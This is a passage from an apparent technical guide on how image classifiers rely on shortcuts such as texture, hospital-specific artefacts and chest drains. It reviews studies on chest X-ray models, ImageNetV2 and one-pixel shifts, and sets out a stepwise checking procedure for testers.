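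Doshi and colleagues tested more directly whether networks use the arrangement of the whole object. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which show one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network got a pair right only if it named both animals, which guessing would achieve less than 2 percent of the time. ResNet-50 got 16.7 percent of the 72 pairs right. Networks restricted to small patches got between 1.4 and 5.5 percent, although the best of them classified 61 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

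The same test shows that a high shape bias does not guarantee that a model recognises whole shapes well. Training on painted pictures raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Two vision transformers of the same size, with similar ImageNet accuracy, scored 23.6 and 77.8 percent. The higher-scoring model, SigLIP, had learned from pictures paired with text.

### What remains of "networks see texture, people see shape"

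The evidence supports the claim about people fairly well. They recognised objects with little texture in both studies, and shuffling affected them less than it affected nearly all the networks. However, they lost about a quarter of their accuracy without local shape, so they also depend on detail.

Convolutional networks with basic ImageNet training depend on small-scale detail more than people do, whether one calls that detail texture or local shape. Their texture bias varies with the test. ResNet-50 had a texture bias of 77.9 percent on Geirhos and colleagues' pictures, but *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, 2026) reports 55.1 percent for a baseline ResNet-50.

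Kim and colleagues obtained 49 percent with a new set of pictures that show each cue separately. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten they recognise mainly by texture, and made sure that networks could recognise both cues. This design partly explains why the result is near the middle, so the test is more useful for comparing networks than for deciding whether networks in general prefer texture.

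A network may also contain information about shape that its answers do not reflect. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used small classifiers, called probes, to test whether vision transformers' internal features distinguish an object from its background. When the researchers filled both areas with random textures or colours, the probes still worked well for most of the networks. This shows that the information is in the network, but a probe cannot show that the network uses it to name the object.

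### Photographs, medical images and satellite pictures

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of photographs, medical images and *remote sensing* images (pictures of the ground from aircraft or satellites). Because the datasets differ in their number of categories, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on unaltered images counts as 1:

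relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

The networks for photographs depended most on local shape. Those for medical images were more sensitive to colour than the others, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Removing texture lowered accuracy moderately on images of tissue and blood cells, but made relatively little difference for retinas and skin lesions. In remote sensing, removing texture greatly lowered accuracy on all five datasets, and removing colour also lowered it notably. This makes sense for categories such as farmland, which have a characteristic surface but no fixed outline.

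Differences in training explain part of the contrast. Most of the photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and remote sensing networks were trained from scratch. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the remote sensing networks on ImageNet too, the losses from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20 percent. Some of the medical networks also had low accuracy to begin with, so they had less to lose. The retina network averaged only 44 percent across its categories.

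Testers should therefore not assume that findings about photographs apply to other kinds of images. If a model classifies stained tissue, small changes in colour are worth testing early, even if a pathologist would hardly notice them. If it classifies land use, smoothing or lower resolution may matter more.

### Vision-language models

A *vision-language model* takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It usually combines a vision encoder such as CLIP, which turns the picture into features, with a large language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the original cue-conflict pictures and asked them to choose the best description from the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent, compared with about 60 percent for CLIP alone and 96 percent for people. The results were similar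 when the models wrote a short caption instead.

Most of the models scored higher than CLIP, but adding a language model does not always increase the use of shape. Gavrikov and colleagues compared each of eleven models with its own vision encoder and found that the model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher. They also moved one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 percent by changing only the prompt, with little effect on its accuracy. A test of a vision-language model should therefore use the prompts that the model's users will give it.

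Tests with Kim and colleagues' newer pictures found a preference for shape in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large vision networks. OpenCLIP learned from pictures with captions, and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. The original test found no clear preference in two of the three OpenCLIP models. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a marked shift from texture towards shape in networks guided by language during training, although on a dataset of small pictures.

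Recognising shapes in general is harder for a model than labelling a cat with an elephant's texture as a cat. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could match identical shapes when their orientation, texture, colour or surroundings differed. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families performed well below people, and had particular trouble with abstract shapes that belong to no obvious category. A model with a high shape bias on familiar animals may therefore still fail on an unusual machine part. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies, so the older models' scores are a reason to test a current model but do not predict its results.

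### Choosing a test

Someone deciding whether to trust a model in a particular setting should usually start with suppression. It works on any kind of image, and the tester can choose alterations that resemble changes the model is likely to meet in use, such as a camera that smooths noise or a scanner with different colours. The alterations need not be equally strong if the aim is to measure how much worse the model performs after a realistic change, but they do if the tester wants to claim that the model depends more on one feature than on another.

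The images should be a random sample of what the model will receive, not the ones it classifies most confidently. If an alteration adds an artefact, such as seams, a control version should have the same artefact but keep the feature. Showing the altered images to a few users is also useful, because an image's appearance will mislead them about the model when they recognise it easily and the model gets it wrong.

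A cue-conflict test is more suitable when two features nearly always occur together and the tester wants to know which one the model follows. The tester should keep the texture out of the background, let the model choose from all its usual answers, and report the accuracy for each cue as well as the ratio. If the task depends on how the parts of an object fit together, an anagram test is more informative than either.

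All of these tests require the tester to name the features in advance. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024), by Hoak and McDaniel, describes a more open-ended method. They gave models pictures that contained only a texture and counted which objects the models named. Some of the links were expected, such as a waffle pattern with a waffle iron, but others were surprising, such as polka dots with shower curtains. Testers can then add the surprising links to their list of features to test.

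## Chest X-rays: changes of hospital that the reader of the image does not notice

Besides shape, texture and colour, a medical imaging model might use signs of which hospital an image came from. A network can often recognise the hospital from differences that radiologists ignore. If one hospital has many more cases of a disease than another, a model can use those differences to predict the disease. Its errors may then increase without warning at a hospital where those differences no longer predict the disease.

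### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network in Indiana.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
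|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| X-rays with a pneumonia label | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Average age of patients | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |

Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use when a patient is too unstable to go to the radiology department. All the Indiana images were of outpatients. The labels also differed slightly in meaning, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two.

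Zech and colleagues trained three versions of the same kind of network, one on images from NIH, one on images from Mount Sinai, and one on both. They then tested each version on new patients. The table shows the AUCs.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
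| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled internal test but only 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled score is strange, because the network scored only 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. At each hospital it did about as well as a network trained only there, and it had a large advantage only when the test mixed images from both.

### What the hospital alone predicts

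Suppose a rule gives every Mount Sinai image a score of 1 and every NIH image a score of 0, whatever the lungs look like. Many comparisons between an image with pneumonia and one without will then be ties, and AUC counts a tie as half. Let p be the share of the pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and q the share of the other images that do. The pneumonia image has the higher score with probability p(1 − q), and the scores are equal with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so:

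AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

In the full dataset, p = 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915 and q = 27,881 / 138,648 = 0.201, which gives an AUC of about 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on their test images and obtained 0.861. The difference probably comes from how patients were split between the training and test sets. The reported accuracy figures imply that about 35.7 percent of the Mount Sinai test images had pneumonia, slightly more than in the full dataset.

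The fair comparison for the pooled score of 0.931 is therefore 0.861 and not 0.5. The same counts also suggest where the rest of the score came from. About 73 percent of the comparisons are between a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai and a pneumonia-free image from NIH. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get all of these right. It would get the opposite comparisons, which make up 1.7 percent, all wrong. If it did as well within each hospital as the real network did, its pooled AUC would be:

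0.731 × 1 + 0.017 × 0 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 ≈ 0.929

The network could have reached its pooled score without being better at finding pneumonia than its scores at the separate hospitals suggest, though this does not prove that it ranked the images this way.

The pooled test also gave far too low an estimate of how many false alarms to expect at each hospital. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose the threshold that caught 95 percent of pneumonia cases. With these thresholds, the network raised a false alarm for 29 percent of the pooled images without pneumonia. The figure was 55 percent at Mount Sinai and 77 percent at NIH, the two hospitals that had supplied the training images, and 77 percent at Indiana.

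### Did the network learn anything about pneumonia?

The Indiana results conflict with a frequent retelling of this study, in which the network learned to recognise hospitals and little or nothing about pneumonia. All the Indiana images came from one hospital system, so a rule based only on the hospital system would score 0.5 there. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 for the network trained on NIH alone and 0.756 for the one trained on Mount Sinai alone.

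The network's advantage over the two single-hospital networks in Indiana is uncertain, since there were only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap. The single-hospital networks also did not do significantly worse in Indiana than on their internal tests. The network seems to have learned both signs that carried over to Indiana and the difference between hospitals, and both seem to have raised its score on the pooled test. Some of the signs that carried over may themselves have been shortcuts.

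### Changing only the pneumonia rates

To test whether unequal pneumonia rates caused the inflated scores, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 percent in every set and the same for men and women. Only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. The hospital-only column in the table is calculated from the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, using the formula above.

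| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals' pneumonia rates were equal, the network did about equally well on the internal test and in Indiana. As the difference between the rates grew, the internal AUC rose, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is the study's best evidence that the networks relied on which hospital an image came from, because the researchers changed the rates themselves instead of comparing hospitals that differ in many ways.

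The AUC in Indiana fell as the internal AUC rose, but the fall is less certain. The Indiana confidence intervals for equal rates (0.645 to 0.819) and for the most extreme Mount Sinai set (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the extreme sets, nearly all the pneumonia cases also came from one hospital, so the network had less varied examples of the disease to learn from. This could have lowered its score in Indiana even if it had not used the hospital to make its predictions.

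### How networks recognise a hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95 percent), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98 percent) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6 percent).

They then made activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the network's prediction. The maps divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 squares. On average, 35.7 of the squares indicated NIH with at least 95 percent certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such squares. The corners were especially influential, as were the metal tokens technicians use to mark left or right. But covering the tokens would probably not have hidden the hospital, since most of the image contained clues. The maps cannot show exactly how small a piece of the image would be enough to identify the hospital, because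 each square in the network's last layer also depends on the area around it.

Zech and colleagues did not test whether radiologists could tell the hospitals apart, but their experience with departments inside Mount Sinai suggests that people can miss even visible clues. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images had distinctive text and an inverted colour scheme, in which air looks white. These differences are easy to see once pointed out, but the researchers noticed them only after going through the images by hand.

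Even if a network identifies the source of an X-ray perfectly, this may do little to help it predict pneumonia. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 percent on the wards and 32.8 percent in the emergency department, and about 93 percent of these X-rays came from the wards. With these figures, the formula gives an AUC of about 0.51 for a rule that uses only the department. The hospital was a much more useful shortcut because pneumonia rates differed far more between hospitals.

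### Patient characteristics that people cannot see

Networks can also detect patient characteristics that clinicians cannot see in the scan. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) showed that networks could recognise patients' race from medical scans. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that such predictions work for several kinds of scan, even where human experts cannot see the signal. They add that networks can classify sex and race from brain MRI scans, while clinicians generally cannot identify features that would let them do so reliably.

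Hill and colleagues (2024) reported that networks could predict aspects of people's diet from knee X-rays. A knee X-ray is unlikely to show what someone eats, so the networks probably used some other difference between the patients or their images that correlated with diet. Predicting something better than chance is therefore weak evidence that the image contains a medical sign of it.

### COVID-19 models and the limits of external tests

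Both hospitals in the pneumonia study had some cases of the disease, but in many early datasets for detecting COVID-19, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images came from another. In the formula, this means p = 1 and q = 0, so a rule that recognises the source has a perfect AUC of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with negative images from NIH. Their networks did very well on an internal test, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. They then trained networks on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative collections came from the same region and research team. These networks also did well internally and poorly on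 the first dataset, which shows that choosing hospitals that seem similar is not enough to prevent the problem.

The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, so it was not just a result of using a large model. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled as infected may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

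DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the left-or-right markers between positive and negative images. The networks' estimated odds of COVID-19 moved towards the class that usually had that kind of marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so disturbing the image did not fully explain the result. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of an image also raised the estimated odds, because patients in the positive collection tended to be in a different position.

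In another experiment, DeGrave and colleagues trained a program to make negative images look like positive ones and vice versa. The program changed markers and image borders, but it also changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of the disease. The networks may therefore have learned some of the right features, though the researchers conclude that these explained only a minority of the networks' performance.

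The external test could also have missed some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or back, in images from a different dataset. If more of the COVID-19 patients were men at both the old and new hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still do well on both tests.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* takes a narrower approach and checks a dataset for particular shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. Each "detective" is a network that responds to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If that property alone separates the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical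 professionals had curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, because the networks detect only the kinds they were built to find.

### Separating the hospital from the machine

A model can also perform worse at a new hospital when its training data gave it no way to use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) tested this with X-rays from two Spanish hospitals. Half of the images from each hospital and each machine showed COVID-19, so neither the hospital nor the machine predicted the diagnosis.

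They trained a network on 300 images from one model of Fujifilm machine at the first hospital. At the second hospital, its AUC was 0.098 lower with the same model of machine and 0.189 lower with a Carestream machine, which processed its images differently. With a General Electric machine, it was 0.335 lower, and the network did no better than guessing. That machine also had a different response function, the relation between the amount of radiation reaching the detector and the signal it records.

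These numbers come from test sets of only 94 images, and a network trained on more than 300 images might have performed better. Still, the study shows why a hospital should ask about the X-ray machines as well as the patients. Two hospitals with similar patients may produce very different inputs for a model, and one hospital's inputs may also become very different if it replaces its equipment.

### Chest drains and text in the corner

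Some shortcuts exist at almost every hospital because they are part of normal care. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or *pneumothorax*, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. X-rays with a drain are therefore more likely to have a pneumothorax label. Zech and colleagues point out that a model that detects drains could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need a diagnosis.

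Newer kinds of model still have this problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied MedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP trained on chest X-rays and reports. They kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on its internal features. The final classifier detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.840 in images with drains and 0.812 in images without them.

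This gap is much smaller than one that Pedersen and colleagues cite from earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network scored 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. But the studies used different models and drain labels, so the smaller gap does not show that newer models have overcome the problem. According to the labels in the MedCLIP study, drains were present in 63 percent of the images with pneumothorax and 46 percent of those without. Predicting pneumothorax from the presence of a drain alone would therefore score only 0.59. But a program produced the drain labels for the images without pneumothorax, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected contained a drain despite the label "no drain".

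Pedersen and colleagues also looked for shortcuts based on particular scanners, but the result was inconclusive. In one comparison, the test set had only four positive images from one manufacturer's machines. That manufacturer's images also had an "R" marker in the corner, so the researchers could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to the scanner or the marker.

Text in the corner of an X-ray can attract a network's attention without changing its diagnosis. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a vision transformer trained on everyday pictures. Attention heads determine which patches of a picture the network draws on, and one of them focused on the top left corner instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When the researchers replaced the text with realistic-looking tissue, the head focused more on the lungs in those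 images.

They then disabled the head in a version of the network that had learned to classify chest diseases. The network's answer changed for 4.9 percent of the images in which the head had focused on the corner, and for 5.2 percent of the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi think that other parts of the network carry the same information. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the text had little influence on the diagnosis.

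### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

Markers are fairly simple to swap, but some possible shortcuts are harder to edit. For example, diseases often occur together, so a model might predict pneumonia partly because it has detected an enlarged heart. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built an image generator that adds a chosen finding to a real X-ray while trying to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

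Two radiology readers judged 93 percent of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight findings, the generator added the requested finding in 89 to 99 percent of cases. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, from the later experiments.

Cooke and colleagues then edited normal X-rays and gave the original and edited versions to four existing models, including two *foundation models*, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Adding one disease changed every model's predictions for the other diseases. Ark+, one of the foundation models, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other findings.

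Part of this increase may be correct, because many of the edited images did show an enlarged heart. It appeared in 35 to 50 percent of the images for most other requested findings, and in 92 percent when the researchers requested fluid in the lungs. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may leave changes that people cannot see, and they did not include unedited images in the reader study. Images that passed through the generator without gaining a disease would be a useful control, because they would show how much the editing itself affects the model.

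Training with edited images improved AUC by 3 to 19 percent on internal tests and, for five of the six findings, by 1 to 11 percent on external tests. But models trained on much larger collections still did better on external data, so edited images did not make up for a lack of varied real ones.

### Locating and reducing a shortcut

A tester who suspects a shortcut can use OSCAR, a method by Achara and colleagues, to look for the parts of the image involved. OSCAR compares three networks. One is the model under test. Another predicts the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex, and a third learns the medical task from data in which the shortcut does not predict the disease. For each network, OSCAR ranks image regions by their average importance.

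The method then asks whether the model under test and the shortcut network favour the same regions for reasons that the balanced network does not explain. It predicts each of their rankings from the balanced network's ranking, keeps the errors e_test and e_shortcut, and calculates:

ρ = correlation(e_test, e_shortcut)

Achara and colleagues tried this on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which nearly all the patients with fluid were women and nearly all those without it were men. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image. It fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced.

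Their results also show why a site classifier alone cannot prove that a diagnostic model uses a shortcut. A simple classifier predicted sex from the internal features of the biased ResNet-50 network with an AUC of 0.924, and from those of the balanced network with an AUC of 0.909. Both networks' features contained information about sex, but the biased network did much worse on its worst-performing group of patients.

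*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several ways to reduce reliance on a known shortcut. In CheXpert, it also used sex as the shortcut and fluid around the lungs as the condition to detect, with sex matching the presence or absence of fluid in 95 percent of the training images. In a dataset of retinal scans, the shortcut was an artificial change that imitated scanner noise. The hardest test reversed the link between shortcut and disease, so that combinations that were rare in training became common.

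The simplest remedy was *rebalancing*, in which the network trains more often on the rare combinations. The researchers also tried dividing the network's features into a part for the disease, z₁, and a part for the shortcut, z₂. The training loss then includes a penalty if the two parts depend on each other:

L = L_classification + λD(z₁, z₂)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D measures the dependence. One version of D is *distance correlation*, which is zero only if the two parts are statistically independent. The table shows the average AUCs.

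| Training method | X-rays, original test | X-rays, link reversed | Retinal scans, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

For X-rays, rebalancing produced nearly all the improvement, and the extra 0.01 from adding distance correlation is well within the variation between training runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans. The ordinary network scored 0.79 on the original X-ray test, which would have been little indication that it would do worse than guessing when the link reversed.

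Rebalancing requires a record of the shortcut for each training image and at least a few examples of every combination of shortcut and diagnosis. In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, no positive images came from NIH, so there were none to train on more often, and the hospital would have to collect new data.

Another method, described by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, needs only a small set of images without the shortcut. They trained a "teacher" network on these images and used it to guide a "student" network that learned from the larger, biased dataset. They report that the student often did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data. Someone still has to choose the teacher's images, and may miss a shortcut that people cannot see.

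### The order in which to run the checks

Checks that need only existing records and predictions are a sensible place to start, because they show which of the more laborious checks are worth doing. A hospital that buys a finished model can ask the developer for the counts in step 1 and run most of the other checks on its own images.

1. **Count the cases from each source.** Work out the disease rate for each hospital, department and type of machine, and use the formula to find the AUC of a rule that looks only at the source. If it is close to 0.5, recognising the source would help the model little, although a new machine could still cause errors. Software can help to find other differences, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free program that checks large collections and suggests images for people to review.
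2. **Score the model at each source separately.** Use the threshold that the model will have in practice, and count missed cases and false alarms as well as AUC. A pooled AUC that is higher than the AUC at every single source is a warning sign.
3. **Train a network to recognise the source.** Try it on whole images, then on images without their markers and borders. Ask a few radiologists to do the same task. If the network is nearly always right and the radiologists are guessing, they are unlikely to notice a change of hospital. A general test for a shift between two batches can also detect the change, but neither kind of test shows whether the diagnostic model uses it.
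4. **Test the model at several outside hospitals.** Include different machines and patients, and enough positive cases to give a precise result. Check whether sex, beam direction and treatment devices have the same relation to the disease as in the training data, since an external test will not expose a shortcut that still works.
5. **Compare patients with and without each suspected shortcut.** For pneumothorax, this means testing patients without drains separately. Check a sample of the drain labels by hand first.
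6. **Edit the suspected feature.** Swap markers or cover text, and make a control edit of the same size elsewhere in the image. If the feature is another disease, use an image generator and have a radiologist check what it has added.
7. **If the edits change the diagnosis, find the regions involved and retrain.** Start with rebalancing if the data contain every combination of shortcut and disease. Then repeat the checks from step 2, because the new model may have picked up a different shortcut.

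## Everyday pictures and text that look ordinary but are new to the model

A hospital knows when it starts using a model trained on other hospitals' images, but someone who gives a model an ordinary photograph or a plain English question usually has no warning that the input may differ from the model's training data. Researchers have looked for these hidden differences by rebuilding a famous test set, moving pictures by a pixel, and changing the punctuation of a question.

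### A second test set made by the same recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make a new ImageNet test set as similar as possible to the original. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, from a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check the labels using the original instructions. The new set, ImageNetV2, contains 10,000 pictures, enough that chance should change a network's score by only about one percentage point.

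Instead, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best network dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5 to 44.0. One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years adjusting their networks to do well on the original test pictures. In that case, the newest networks should have lost the most. But the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less:

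new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A network that scored 10 points higher than another on the original set therefore scored about 11 points higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest pictures they had collected, the scores almost returned to their original levels.

### How people did on both sets

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would also do worse. Five of the researchers learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, practising only on pictures from the original set. They then labelled 1,000 pictures from each set in random order. They could consult a written guide and 100 example pictures per category, and took a median of 26 seconds per picture.

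Many pictures, such as one of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it, have more than one correct label, so Shankar and colleagues accepted any of them. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Quick pictures" are those that the five people labelled in a median time of one minute or less, and the last row is the average of their individual scores.

| | All pictures, original | All pictures, V2 | Quick pictures, original | Quick pictures, V2 |
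|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 94.9 | 91.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 96.2 | 92.3 |
| Five people | 95.2 | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.5 |

Each person's overall accuracy differed by at most one point between the sets, while the networks lost between 5 and 8 points. Training FixRes on a billion Instagram pictures before ImageNet did not close the gap. The networks also lost accuracy on the quick pictures, so a user who easily recognises a photograph has no good reason to expect the model's usual accuracy on it.

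The study had only five participants, all of them experts by the end of their training. With 1,000 pictures per set, the difference for any one person is also uncertain by about two points in either direction. Three participants had seen the test pictures at least six months earlier, while checking labels, but the scores of the two who had not were just as stable.

### Were the new pictures harder after all?

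Recht and colleagues tried to make the two sets equally difficult by matching their *selection frequency*, the share of crowd workers who agree that a picture shows the object in its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that this matching went wrong because each picture's selection frequency was estimated from only about ten workers.

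Suppose nine out of ten workers accept a picture. Its true selection frequency is probably high if it comes from ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most of the confusing pictures. A picture with the same score from a fresh Flickr search, where confusing pictures are common, is more likely to have been shown to workers who happened to be unusually willing to accept it. Matching pictures from the two sources on their measured scores therefore tends to put harder pictures in the new set.

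Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each picture receives n judgements. Two parameters, α and β, describe the spread of selection frequencies among the Flickr pictures. The share of the new set that has the intended distribution is then:

n / (n + α + β)

The rest of the set has the distribution of unfiltered Flickr pictures. With α = β = 2 and ten judgements per picture, this part is 4/14 of the set, or about 29 percent. Removing the problem completely would take infinitely many judgements.

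Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new judgements per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original set and 80.7 percent for ImageNetV2, although Recht and colleagues had found a slightly higher frequency for the new set. Adjusting for the new measurements reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 judgements are still noisy, and two ways of correcting for the remaining noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points and 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) respectively.

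This can be true even though the scores of Shankar and colleagues' five labellers were stable. The crowd workers picked matching pictures out of grids of 48, while the labellers could study each picture and look up the category. The labellers handled 77 percent of the original pictures within a minute, compared with 73 percent of the new ones. The new pictures may have been slightly less typical of their labels, which took people a little more effort but did not lead them to the wrong answer. A person seeing these pictures one at a time would hardly notice the difference, since the objects are still recognisable.

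### Pictures with several right answers

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to a greater number of pictures with several valid labels. The usual score counts only one label as correct, so a network that names the mouse in a picture labelled "desk" gets no credit. Across 315 networks, the drop under the usual score ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted, it ranged from 0 to 11, and 78 networks lost less than one point. On a stricter score, which checks whether a network ranks all the valid labels at the top, it ranged from 0 to 6.

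However, the additional labels for the two sets came from different projects. For the original set, Anzaku and colleagues used labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). *Are we done with ImageNet?* sent only 24,889 of the 50,000 pictures to human reviewers. It left out the rest because all its models agreed with the existing label, so any second valid label on those pictures went unrecorded. About 16 percent of the original pictures have several right answers by these labels, compared with 48 percent in ImageNetV2.

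Shankar and colleagues labelled samples of both sets themselves and found a much smaller difference, which Anzaku and colleagues give as 30.0 versus 34.4 percent. If ImageNetV2 was simply labelled more generously, networks would get credit there for answers that count as wrong on the original set, and the gap would shrink even if the networks handled the new pictures no better. Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge that some difference remains when they compare pictures with the same number of labels.

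Wrong labels also complicate the comparison. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the ImageNetV2 pictures that all 66 networks in one group got wrong and found that 67 percent were mislabelled. Testers should therefore check the labels of such pictures before using them as examples of a hidden shift.

Engstrom and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 points corrects for harder pictures but still counts some valid answers as wrong. Shankar and colleagues' estimate of 5 to 8 points accepts valid answers but doesn't correct for harder pictures. Correcting for both would probably leave a drop of a few points at most, and perhaps almost none for some networks. ImageNetV2 is therefore good evidence that a change people hardly notice can lower a model's score, but weaker evidence that networks fail badly on ordinary new photographs.

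### Moving a picture by one pixel

A much simpler change avoids the question of whether two sets are equally difficult. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut a 224-pixel-wide window out of a 256-pixel-wide picture, then moved the window by one pixel. One column of pixels disappears at one edge and a new one appears at the other, as if the camera had turned very slightly. The object stays fully in view, and the two pictures look the same to a person.

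They measured the effect in two ways. *Consistency* is the probability that a picture keeps its original label after a random shift. *Adversarial robustness* is the share of pictures whose label stays the same under every allowed shift. The table converts both into the percentage of pictures whose label changes.

| | Random one-pixel shift | Worst one-pixel shift | Worst shift, size nine |
|---|---|---|---|
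| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 |

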